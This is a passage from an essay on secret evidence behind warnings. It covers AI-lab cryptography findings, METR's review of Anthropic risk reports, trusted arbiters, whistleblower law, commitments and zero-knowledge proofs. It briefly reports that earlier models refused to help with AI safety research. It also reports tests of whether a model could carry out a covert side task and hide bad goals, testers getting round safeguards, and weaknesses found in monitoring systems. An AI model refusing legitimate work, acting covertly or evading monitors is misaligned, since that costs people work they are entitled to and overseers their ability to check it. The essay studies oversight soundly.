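Even so, the labs had a much better excuse for withholding their methods than most AI forecasters have for withholding their reasoning. Their evidence concerned a specific weakness in systems that billions of people use, and an attacker could have used it directly to cause harm. The case for silence is weakest when others may already know about the weakness. That possibility was a reason to warn people quickly, and the government did eventually warn them.

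OpenAI's position is harder to make consistent. In the joint statement, the labs defended testing their models on cryptography because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". But *The Information* reported that Chen told staff to stop. He may have meant only that such work should be tightly controlled and not left to any researcher's initiative. A general halt would leave others to find the next weakness.

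### Why people could act without the reasons

For most organisations, the hidden details would have changed little about what to do, because they were planning to move to post-quantum cryptography anyway. The warning gave them a reason to move sooner. NIST had already approved the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and companies had been adopting them because of quantum computers. New purchases for US national security systems would have to use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order in June had required federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031.

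The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. If data must stay secret for *x* years, switching will take *y* years and an attack is *z* years away, then there is a problem when

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must protect its records for ten years and needs three years to switch encryption. If an attack will arrive within 13 years, the hospital is already late, whether the attack comes from a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery. The hospital therefore had good reason to switch before the NSA's warning, though expecting an attack sooner makes that reason stronger.

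The remedy also works whether the weakness is in RSA or elliptic curves, since ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace both. A hybrid also offers some protection if ML-KEM turns out to be weak, because an attacker has to break both parts of the hybrid. That protection mattered because Anthropic had reported that week that it was slightly less confident in the mathematics behind the new standards.

The earlier rule for precautions can show how much this helps. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, prevents a loss of *L* if the threat is real and brings a benefit of *B* even if it is not. It is worth taking when the probability of the threat is above

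(*C* − *B*) / *L*.

Suppose switching early costs $10 million, would prevent a $20 million loss if the threat is real, and is worth $8 million anyway as protection against quantum computers. Switching is then justified if the probability of the threat is above 10%. If the switch had no other use, the threshold would be 50%. An unexplained warning that leaves a listener 25% sure of the threat would therefore justify switching only in the first case.

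Warnings about the date of AGI are usually in the second situation. There is no standard fix for a society that isn't ready, and people who agree that AGI is five years away disagree about whether to stop building it, build it first or regulate whoever does. The choice often depends on how AGI will be built, which is the part kept secret. If AGI will come from enormous training runs, a government could slow it down by limiting access to chips. That would do little if, as Byrnes expects, AGI comes from a compact new algorithm. In the encryption case, the NSA could say what to do without saying why, but a forecaster who hides the route to AGI has often hidden the information that would show which remedy might work.

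A company that adopts ML-KEM five years before it has to loses some money but gains a safer system, while a student who gives up a degree because AGI is supposedly three years away may get nothing in return if AGI takes thirty years.

A forecaster who can't explain a short timeline can still recommend measures that would be useful on a long one. Better security for AI models is an example, because thieves already have reasons to steal them. But such measures tend to be modest, and people who issue these warnings often want much larger ones.

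The encryption secret also needs to be kept only until most systems have switched. The labs could then publish their methods and let cryptographers check whether the warning was justified, although they have not promised to. A secret route to AGI stays dangerous until somebody builds AGI, and by then it will be too late for the warning to help anyone prepare.

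## Can someone trusted check the evidence in private?

If the public can't safely see the reasons for a warning, someone could check them on its behalf. Taylor proposed this in 2019 for Alice, the imagined researcher who can't explain why a topic is dangerous without revealing the danger. Alice would tell everything to Carol, a trusted arbiter, and Carol would tell the public how realistic the danger was.

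Other participants objected that no arbiter has everybody's trust. They said that people who trust Carol rely mostly on private impressions of her, which they can't pass on to a stranger, and that asking her to look at a topic draws attention to it. Taylor replied that a chain of people trusted by both sides might be enough.

A chain can work, though each link weakens the message. Suppose Alice's unexplained warning has left a listener 25% sure of the threat, as in the earlier example. Carol would confirm 80% of real threats and 10% of false ones, so her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises belief to 73%. Now suppose the listener doesn't know Carol, and hears her verdict from a go-between who gets it backwards one time in ten. The ratio falls to

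(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 4.1,

and belief rises only to 58%. With a second go-between it rises to 49%. That is still nearly double the starting figure, and nobody but Carol has had to learn the secret.

Routine inspections would also partly address the worry about attention. If Carol inspected every AI company four times a year, rivals would learn nothing from any one visit, whereas they would learn a lot from a sudden request for her opinion on an obscure branch of learning theory.

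### A panel of cryptographers

Anthropic used something like Carol for its lattice papers. On 16 November 2026 it shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The panel published its assessment on 30 November, the same day the papers came out.

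The main paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Against the best earlier attacks, bits of security grow roughly in proportion to *n*, the size of each structured block, so doubling *n* from 256 to 512 roughly doubles the bits. The new attack takes roughly *n* to the power log *n* steps, so the bits grow only with the square of log *n*. The same doubling of *n* raises (log₂ *n*)² from 64 to 81, or about a quarter. Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that if the result was correct, nobody could still consider these problems hard for quantum computers.

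People who run computer systems also needed to know how much computation the attack would take. CIRG's panel estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, on assumptions that favour the attacker. The standards gain security by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, but advised everyone to continue switching to the new standards.

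Anthropic decided who saw the papers early. The panel's statement does not name its members, say whether anyone disagreed or disclose any conflicts of interest. These would be serious gaps if readers had to rely on the panel, but Anthropic had published the main papers and proofs, so any cryptographer could check the estimate.

The panel did rely on Anthropic on one point. The company said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The panel treated this, along with some of the new theorems, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. But a failed search is reassuring only if the searchers tried hard. The panel seems to have recognised this, because it urged AI labs to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each.

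The assessment also covered only the lattice papers. Anthropic had separately found the undisclosed weaknesses behind the official warning of 2 December, so anyone who took the panel's calm statement to apply to encryption in general was shown to be wrong within two days.

### Reading what the lab blacked out

Reviewers have a harder job when the evidence stays secret. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under this condition since METR (2025) examined the first one and found its redactions justified on balance. Anthropic shows METR the full text, including passages it will hide from the public, and METR publishes its opinion of both the argument and the redactions.

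Anthropic argued in one such report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), evaluators read five hidden passages and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They considered the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of their disagreements with Anthropic. They accepted all five redactions, but found that one passage marked as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

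The public learned more from METR's questions than from its verdict on the redactions. Anthropic had tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR published that admission and became slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

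METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Readers already knew this, so they shouldn't count it again when they weigh METR's agreement.

METR's May review found Anthropic's February report inadequate but accepted the report's conclusion about automated research because of other evidence. A headline such as "outside reviewers agree" would hide that reservation and lead readers to think that Anthropic had made its case.

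### Who controls the reviewer?

The terms of these reviews matter as much as the access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its private information. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious problem, and 50% of those would leave, compared with 10% of the others. A reader who knew that a company had left should then raise the probability that it has a serious problem from 10% to 36%. If the company leaves silently, the reader doesn't know to make that change.

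The terms for outside review at Anthropic changed in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. By then Anthropic had announced that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company will not be able to veto what that team publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still demand some redactions.

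Better access also meant that Anthropic had more to redact. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the published version, but METR had kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing.

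Under the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny, METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the November assessment but took no payment. METR had also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it has little need for Anthropic's money. Most financial auditors, by contrast, take fees from the companies they audit.

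Gyges (2026) still answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. The point about authority seems the strongest, because evaluators who need a company's permission to enter have a reason not to offend it, however honest they are. METR has nevertheless published a good deal that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, including several new weaknesses that one staff member found in three weeks of attacking the company's monitoring systems.

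Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster behind biological anchors, now works at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, because otherwise a company could pick a friendly evaluator and nobody outside would notice. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less time assessing companies' arguments and more time doing their own experiments.

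Secrets can also leak through reviewers, as the lattice paper's title did. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. An arbiter trusted by every AI company would hold all their secrets, which would make it a better target than any one company.

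### Government testers

Governments already have staff with security clearances and long experience of keeping secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both originally AI safety institutes, test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. The companies choose which models to hand over and how much access to give. Testers can use the model but often don't see the training methods or business plans behind it. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the finding that testers could routinely get round the safeguards they examined. At other times the public has seen only a few lines about the tests in a company's own report.

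In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic mentioned that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially when the British institute tested them. METR quoted the passage in its review and added that Anthropic had privately explained why newer models refused less often. METR found the explanation satisfactory but didn't publish it. A reader of the review therefore relies on the British testers for the original finding, on Anthropic for reporting it fairly, and on METR for judging the explanation adequate, a chain much like Taylor's.

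In both countries this testing depends on voluntary agreements. The US institute signed its first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. A government agency that wants its country to win an AI race may also be slow to publicise a danger in a domestic model.

### Employees and regulators

Alice's employer may not want anyone to review her evidence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. They also asked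 that employees be able to make confidential information public without retaliation if those channels failed. The independent body would do Carol's job, but Alice wouldn't need her employer's permission to approach it.

Legislators have since adopted part of this, and proposed more.

| Channel | Who receives the evidence | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" principles | Boards, regulators and an independent expert body | Open letter; binds nobody |
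| California's SB 53: protection for staff | The state attorney general, federal authorities or managers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 53: reports on internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Safety reports under the EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary code; the Commission has had power to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |
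| Evaluators under Amodei's plan | Outside groups such as METR | Voluntary at Anthropic; proposed as law |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Discussion draft in Congress |

SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This protection is narrower than the protection requested in the letter. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who came across the problem by chance might have to rely on the state's older whistleblower laws. It doesn't protect people who go to the press. Someone whose only secret is a good reason to expect AGI by 2030 would also struggle to describe it as a specific danger.

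The same law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, which are the models outsiders know least about. They must normally do this every three months. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public benefits only if officials understand them and act on them. The emergency office is used to dealing with earthquakes and fires, and may need its own trusted expert to assess the reports.

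Companies that sign the EU's code send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign but must still satisfy the AI Act in another way.

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can send its evaluators home, while a bank can't do that with its supervisors. The SAFE AI Act would remove that difference by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December survey by the publication Transformer, the act has one Republican backer and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would have meant mid-2028 even if Congress had passed it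 that month. Companies have also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge isn't law.

Congress could see some of the hidden evidence sooner. Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks legislators should ask for the full METR report. A subpoena would bypass the company's control over access, but members of Congress would then need experts to interpret the evidence.

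### What an attestation has to state

A statement such as "I have seen the evidence and it is concerning" is worth little to a reader, because Carol could write it about almost anything. She could instead write something like this:

> "Alice claims that a new training method would cut the cost of a frontier model by 90%. I read her 40-page argument and repeated her main experiment. I did not check two results that she attributes to a company. Before reading her argument, I gave such a claim a 5% chance of being true. I now give it 30%. Two others read the same material. One gives it 25%, and the other gives it 3% and thinks the method will fail at large scale. I own no shares in AI companies, but Alice and I worked together until 2022. Nobody else was asked to review this. We will publish the argument by May 2029 or explain why not."

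Stating the exact claim keeps readers from thinking the verdict covers more than it does, as some may have done with the cryptographers' statement. If Carol separates what she checked from what she was told, readers can discount what she was only told. The panel did this well when it wrote that "Anthropic said" it had found no better attacks. Reporting disagreement matters because an average of 30% could come from three reviewers who all said 30% or from three who gave different answers. A promised date for releasing the evidence gives Carol a reason to be careful now, since people will eventually compare her statement with it.

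Her two probabilities are more useful than her conclusion. Moving from 5% to 30% means she thinks the evidence multiplies the odds by about 8. A reader who trusts her assessment of the evidence but began at 1% can apply the same factor to get about 8%.

Her remark about other reviewers matters because Alice could have asked several and published only a favorable answer. Suppose she had quietly asked three arbiters, each with Carol's error rates, and would publish any confirmation she got. If the threat is false, the chance that at least one confirms it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 10% with one arbiter. A confirmation should then raise a listener's belief from 25% to only 55%, instead of 73%. A company that chooses its own evaluator can improve its results in the same way, so the statement should include who selected the reviewer and whether anyone else was approached.

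Each of these details reveals a little. Naming a 90% cut in cost would itself be an attention hazard, so Carol might have to write "a large cut" instead. But she can nearly always disclose her conflicts of interest, her confidence and a date without helping anyone build anything.

### A secret argument about timelines

With the lattice papers, experts could agree on whether a proof was correct and roughly how much computation an attack would take. An arbiter could confirm much less of a timeline argument. If Carol had visited the organisation in Taylor's example in 2019, she could have confirmed that its secret reasons existed, that they referred to unpublished techniques, and that any experiments were real. But to confirm that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, she would also have had to judge how much progress those techniques would lead to, and other experts would have disagreed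 with her.

METR's November assessment is the closest anyone has come to a private check by a trusted outsider. Its evaluators had better access than almost any outsider before them, yet METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to read it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa attributes the central judgement to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that some disagreed.

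Small disagreements about the current pace of progress lead to large disagreements about dates. Suppose everyone agreed that some milestone was six years away at the old pace. Anthropic would reach it in 4.6 years at 1.3 times that pace, 3 years at twice the pace, and 2 years at three times the pace. If the pace started at twice the old one and kept doubling every year, it would take 1.6 years. No document in Anthropic's files can settle which of these will happen, because the answer depends on bottlenecks that the company may not have met yet.

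People at the same organisation can also disagree about the model that links the data to the forecast. Thomas Kwa of METR published an analysis of what Anthropic's reported coding gains imply for its researchers' productivity, and noted that colleagues disagreed with its assumptions and conclusion. One such assumption is how easily researchers can substitute extra coding for slower work. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't speed up and coding can't replace, even instantaneous coding would only double their output. If researchers can redesign their projects to need less of that work, the gain could be much larger.

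An arbiter checking a timeline should therefore report the facts separately from the forecast. A single arbiter can check the facts, which might include how much computing power a company used, which experiments it ran and whether the results matched its private predictions. The forecast needs several reviewers, including some who began with long timelines and some who began with short ones. Each should publish the dates they predicted before and after seeing the evidence. If the reviewers with long timelines change their dates almost as much as those with short timelines, the hidden evidence is probably strong. If only those with short timelines change their dates, the evidence probably persuades people who already accept some disputed assumption, such as that a compact algorithm will replace today's language models.

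METR came close to providing such a comparison by accident because, by Mowshowitz's account, its team hadn't expected the acceleration it found. Its estimate is therefore more informative than the same figure from people who had predicted the acceleration. It would have been better still if each evaluator had written down a number before arriving.

The reviewers could also publish predictions that outsiders can check before AGI arrives. If they think a secret route will work, they can give the test scores they expect a company to reach in 18 months, without saying how. If an arbiter had done this for the organisation in Taylor's example, outsiders could have checked several predictions by now and would know how much weight to give the next one.

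## Can a claim be proved without revealing it?

An arbiter helps only if people trust her, and Carol might leak Alice's secret or misjudge it. For some claims, Alice can use cryptography instead, either to seal a statement so that she can't alter it later or to prove that she holds a secret without showing it. These methods are easy to misuse, and in 2026 a cryptocurrency founder and a team at Google both made mistakes with them.

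### Sealing a statement

A commitment works like a sealed envelope left with a notary. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, always produces a 64-character code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Anyone can calculate the code from the text, but the only known way to recover the text from the code is to guess texts until one produces the same code.

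A forecaster who wanted to seal a prediction in December 2026 would do this:

1. Write the exact message, such as "A company will announce AGI by the end of 2034."
2. Generate a long random string, for instance 128 random bits, which fit into 32 characters.
3. Hash the message and the string together, and publish the code somewhere with a reliable date.
4. In 2035, publish the message and the string, so that anyone can hash them and compare the result with the old code.

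A commitment is *hiding* if nobody can learn the message from the code. It is *binding* if the forecaster can't find a second message that gives the same code, and so can't later change the forecast from 2034 to 2041.

Anthropic had briefed Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, on its unpublished lattice paper. On 29 November 2026, he posted a hash of the paper's title without the random string. By Aaronson's account, he wanted to be able to prove later that he had known the title. Michael DeBono recovered it by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched. Mowshowitz puts the recovery at 7:10 the next morning.

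The title has 16 words and begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices". Someone could try to guess it, because the field's vocabulary is small and they can check each guess by hashing it. If rumours and common sense narrow each word to five candidates, there are 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, possible titles. A computer that tests a billion titles a second could test them all in under three minutes.

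With a random string of 128 bits, DeBono would have had to guess the string as well as the title. Even someone who already had the right title would have needed up to 2¹²⁸ attempts to confirm it, as many as it takes to break a cipher with 128-bit security. Hoskinson could have kept the string in a file and published it with the title at any time.

The string matters even more for forecasts than for titles, because a computer could try each of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 in a thousand different wordings almost instantly.

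Anthropic had used commitments on a larger scale that spring, when its model Claude Mythos Preview found large numbers of security flaws in other people's software. More than 99% of them were still unpatched when the company announced the model on 7 April, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic published hashes of the details of many of these flaws and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were fixed. Anyone will then be able to confirm that the company had them in April.

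Until the speaker reveals the original text, a listener can't tell the hash of a description of a grave flaw from the hash of an unrelated text. A commitment therefore gives the listener almost no evidence at first, beyond the speaker's willingness to be checked later. It does prevent the speaker from changing the story in the meantime.

### Opening only the winners

A forecaster can also cheat with sound commitments. Someone could seal ten predictions, one naming each year from 2027 to 2036 as the year of AGI, and later reveal only the correct one. Less obviously, they could seal 20 independent, bold predictions that each have a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the forecaster can then reveal a startling correct prediction with a genuine date.

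A forecaster can fix this by announcing at the start how many predictions there are and when each will be opened. Readers can then count any that stay sealed as misses. A forecaster who opens two of those 20 has done no better than chance, however impressive the two look. A named person has to make the announcement, because an anonymous forecaster could leave the failures in a second account.

Hashing all 20 predictions as one document is stricter still, since nobody can check any of them without seeing the rest. That suits ordinary forecasts, but if one prediction might still be dangerous on the opening date, it is better to hash each separately and publish the codes as a numbered list, so readers at least know which one is missing.

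AI labs could use this method to show how well their staff foresee progress. Before each big training run, a lab could seal its predictions of the new model's test scores, then open them all when it releases the model. Rivals would learn nothing in advance, and outsiders would get a complete record instead of the few dated predictions that executives happen to make in interviews.

### Proving that a secret exists

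A zero-knowledge proof convinces people now, while the secret stays secret. Scientific American's *Hidden Proof* (2026) gives the example of proving that you know the solution to a sudoku puzzle. Suppose that Alice has solved a hard one and Carol doubts it. They can proceed as follows:

1. Alice secretly swaps the digits around at random, so that every 1 becomes a 7, say, and every 7 a 4. The grid still obeys the rules of sudoku.
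2. She makes a separate commitment to each of the 81 cells and gives Carol the codes.
3. Carol chooses one of 28 tests. She can ask to see any of the nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes, or she can ask to see the cells that the puzzle's setter filled in.
4. Alice opens only those cells. A row, column or box must hold nine different digits. The setter's cells must match the printed puzzle once Carol allows for the swap.
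5. They start again with a new swap.

The procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover always succeeds, as Alice will if she has a solution. *Soundness* means that a prover with no solution will almost certainly fail. If Alice has no solution, at least one of the 28 possible tests must fail, so Carol has at least a 1 in 28 chance of catching her in each round. After 500 rounds, the chance that Alice has escaped detection is at most (27/28)⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million.

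*Zero knowledge* means that Carol learns nothing except that Alice has a solution. When Carol opens a row, she sees nine different digits in a random order, which she could have written down herself. She could even forge a record of the whole exchange by choosing each question first and filling in only the cells it would open. Since someone who doesn't know the solution could produce the same record, the record can't contain information about the solution. The record convinces Carol only because she knows she chose her questions after Alice had committed.

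Software can now prove the result of almost any calculation without revealing the inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a program that adds two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and publishes the answer, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly on some pair of numbers, but a reader can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The program can take its "random" questions from a hash of the prover's secret material instead of from a live questioner, and anyone can check the finished proof years later.

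### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 a team at Google Quantum AI used such a proof to announce a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources. Craig Gidney, a member of the team, had found the main improvement about a year before. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalled that he had meant to publish it as usual but met objections that the details might help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise that would let defenders learn how few resources the attack needed without showing attackers how to carry it out.

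Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, gave a further reason for publishing a proof with the estimate. The value of cryptocurrencies depends partly on public trust, so an alarming but unsupported figure could itself do damage. They urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) claims that a quantum computer could break the 256-bit curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. (A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical ones, and a Toffoli gate is an elementary operation that accounts for most of the running time.) A second version of the attack uses more qubits and fewer gates. The team proved a narrower claim, that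 it has a circuit (a fixed sequence of quantum operations) that adds two points on the curve. The circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and it gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs.

A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would pass all of those tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Passing them doesn't show that the circuit is always right, but it doesn't have to be, because the attack tolerates a small share of wrong answers.

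The cost of the full attack follows from the cost of one addition by a formula that specialists already accepted. The attack performs 28 additions, each with three table lookups that cost 2¹⁶ gates apiece:

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million.

The estimates that alarmed people most depended on assumptions about hardware. The team calculates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about 20 minutes if about one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong and the control system reacts within 10 microseconds. The machine could halve that time by doing part of the work before the target is known. Nobody has built such a machine. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* (Scientific American, September 2026) reports that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

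Bischoff presents Google's finding as a sign that quantum computers could crack common encryption by the end of the decade. The proof doesn't support any date. Gidney himself thinks there is a more than 10% chance that a machine able to do this will exist within years, but he doesn't think it likely.

### A forged proof

The proof also depended on software that had flaws. On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which passed Google's checks and appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. Its stated figures were 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is absurd for this calculation.

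Keegan Ryan, who led the work, had exploited two main mistakes in Google's program. First, the program did not check that every operation in the secret circuit had a valid type. Ryan gave Toffoli gates an invalid type number, so the program carried them out without counting them, although the circuit used almost six million. Second, the program did not check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, which let Ryan erase qubits in a way that no real quantum circuit can.

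Google fixed the program and issued new proofs, and Trail of Bits accepts that the flaws did not affect the scientific claims. But for about two and a half weeks, a reader who relied on the proof alone couldn't have told Google's real circuit from a fake, even though the mathematics of the proof system was sound. Trail of Bits says such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. Readers still have to trust something, but this may be a good exchange because strangers can inspect code. Ryan found the flaws because Google had published its program.

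*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) points to a subtler weakness in this kind of test. The program derives its test inputs from a hash of the circuit, so a designer can get a new set of tests by adding operations that do nothing, and can repeat this until a faulty circuit passes. This is the same trick as in the example of the 20 sealed forecasts. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes 9,024 tests about once in 8,300 attempts, which a patient designer could manage. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% would need about 2¹³⁰ attempts or more, so Google's claim survives the objection, though a claim that the circuit was nearly perfect would not.

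Babbush and colleagues also point out that the proof's security rests on elliptic curves, so anyone who owned the quantum computer they warn about could forge it.

### Did the secrecy backfire?

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a full design with working code. The design, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney congratulated him the same day and confirmed that the key ideas were the same as Google's.

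Schrottenloher had found those ideas in the Google team's earlier work. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive step in adding two points, and about four months before the announcement the team had published a better way to multiply, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover what the proof hid by reading its old papers, and that it had not expected the secret to last the year. Google would have had to hide related results too in order to protect one method. An AI lab that conceals a training method but keeps publishing its other research runs the same risk.

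Google's announcement also led to a public contest called ECDSA.Fail, in which more than a hundred people working with AI agents made four hundred accepted improvements in the first eight weeks. Long and colleagues report one resulting circuit with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates in Google's second version, though they caution that the two counts are not strictly comparable. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is a co-author of both papers.

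Bischoff writes in Scientific American that the attempt at secrecy failed, and the article's subheading says it "backfired". The article also says the secret lasted only a few days, which is wrong by about two months. The attempt indisputably failed, but it backfired only if it also left Google's secret worse protected, or attackers better off, than open publication would have.

Most of the case for publishing openly comes from Gidney. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks announcing a hidden solution could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. He says the contest was a direct consequence of Google's paper. He also points out that criminals and spies can learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly." Gidney had wanted to publish from the beginning, so he was not a neutral judge, but he was also criticising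 his own team's decision.

The secrecy probably did slow other people down for two months. Open publication would have given everyone the circuit on the first day, and the contest adopted its most important technique only after Schrottenloher had published his version of it. The delay mattered very little because nobody had a machine to run the attack on, but it would have mattered a great deal if attackers could have used the method at once and defenders had needed eight weeks to install a fix.

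Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that the estimate was "claimed but unverifiable" until Schrottenloher's publication confirmed it. This undervalues the repaired proof, which anyone could verify. But experts could also learn from the open circuit, adapt it to other curves and improve it, which a proof does not allow.

### Setting a fresh problem

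Many claims can be proved with a simple test. If someone says they can do something nobody else can, a checker can set them a new problem and see whether they solve it. Suppose a lab claims it can forge signatures made with the P-256 curve. The checker creates a new key pair, publishes only the public key, and asks for a valid signature on that morning's newspaper headline. Anyone can verify the signature in a fraction of a second, and the lab reveals nothing about its method.

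Google couldn't use this test because its circuit needs a computer that doesn't exist, so it needed a more complicated proof. A lab that finds only a partial weakness has a similar problem. If its discovery reduces a key's security from 128 bits to 100, the lab still can't break the key, though it could demonstrate the method on a much shorter one.

To test an AI model, the checker might write 20 new mathematics problems. Suppose the best public models solve 10% of such problems and a lab says its secret model solves 60%. If the secret model solves 12 of the 20, a model no better than the public ones would have had about a one in 17 million chance of doing as well. The checker has to keep the problems from the lab until the test begins and set a time limit too short for the lab's mathematicians to solve them. Each problem can be used only once, because the lab has then seen it.

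The test also fails if there is an easier way to get the answer than the one the checker had in mind. Researchers published a data set containing a hidden 300-bit secret, and finding it was supposed to require a quantum computer. Others extracted the secret with ordinary computers.

### Which claims can anyone prove?

These tools suit different kinds of claim about AI.

| Claim | Best tool | What stays open |
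|---|---|---|
| "Our model can do this now" | Fresh problems | How it does it, and at what cost |
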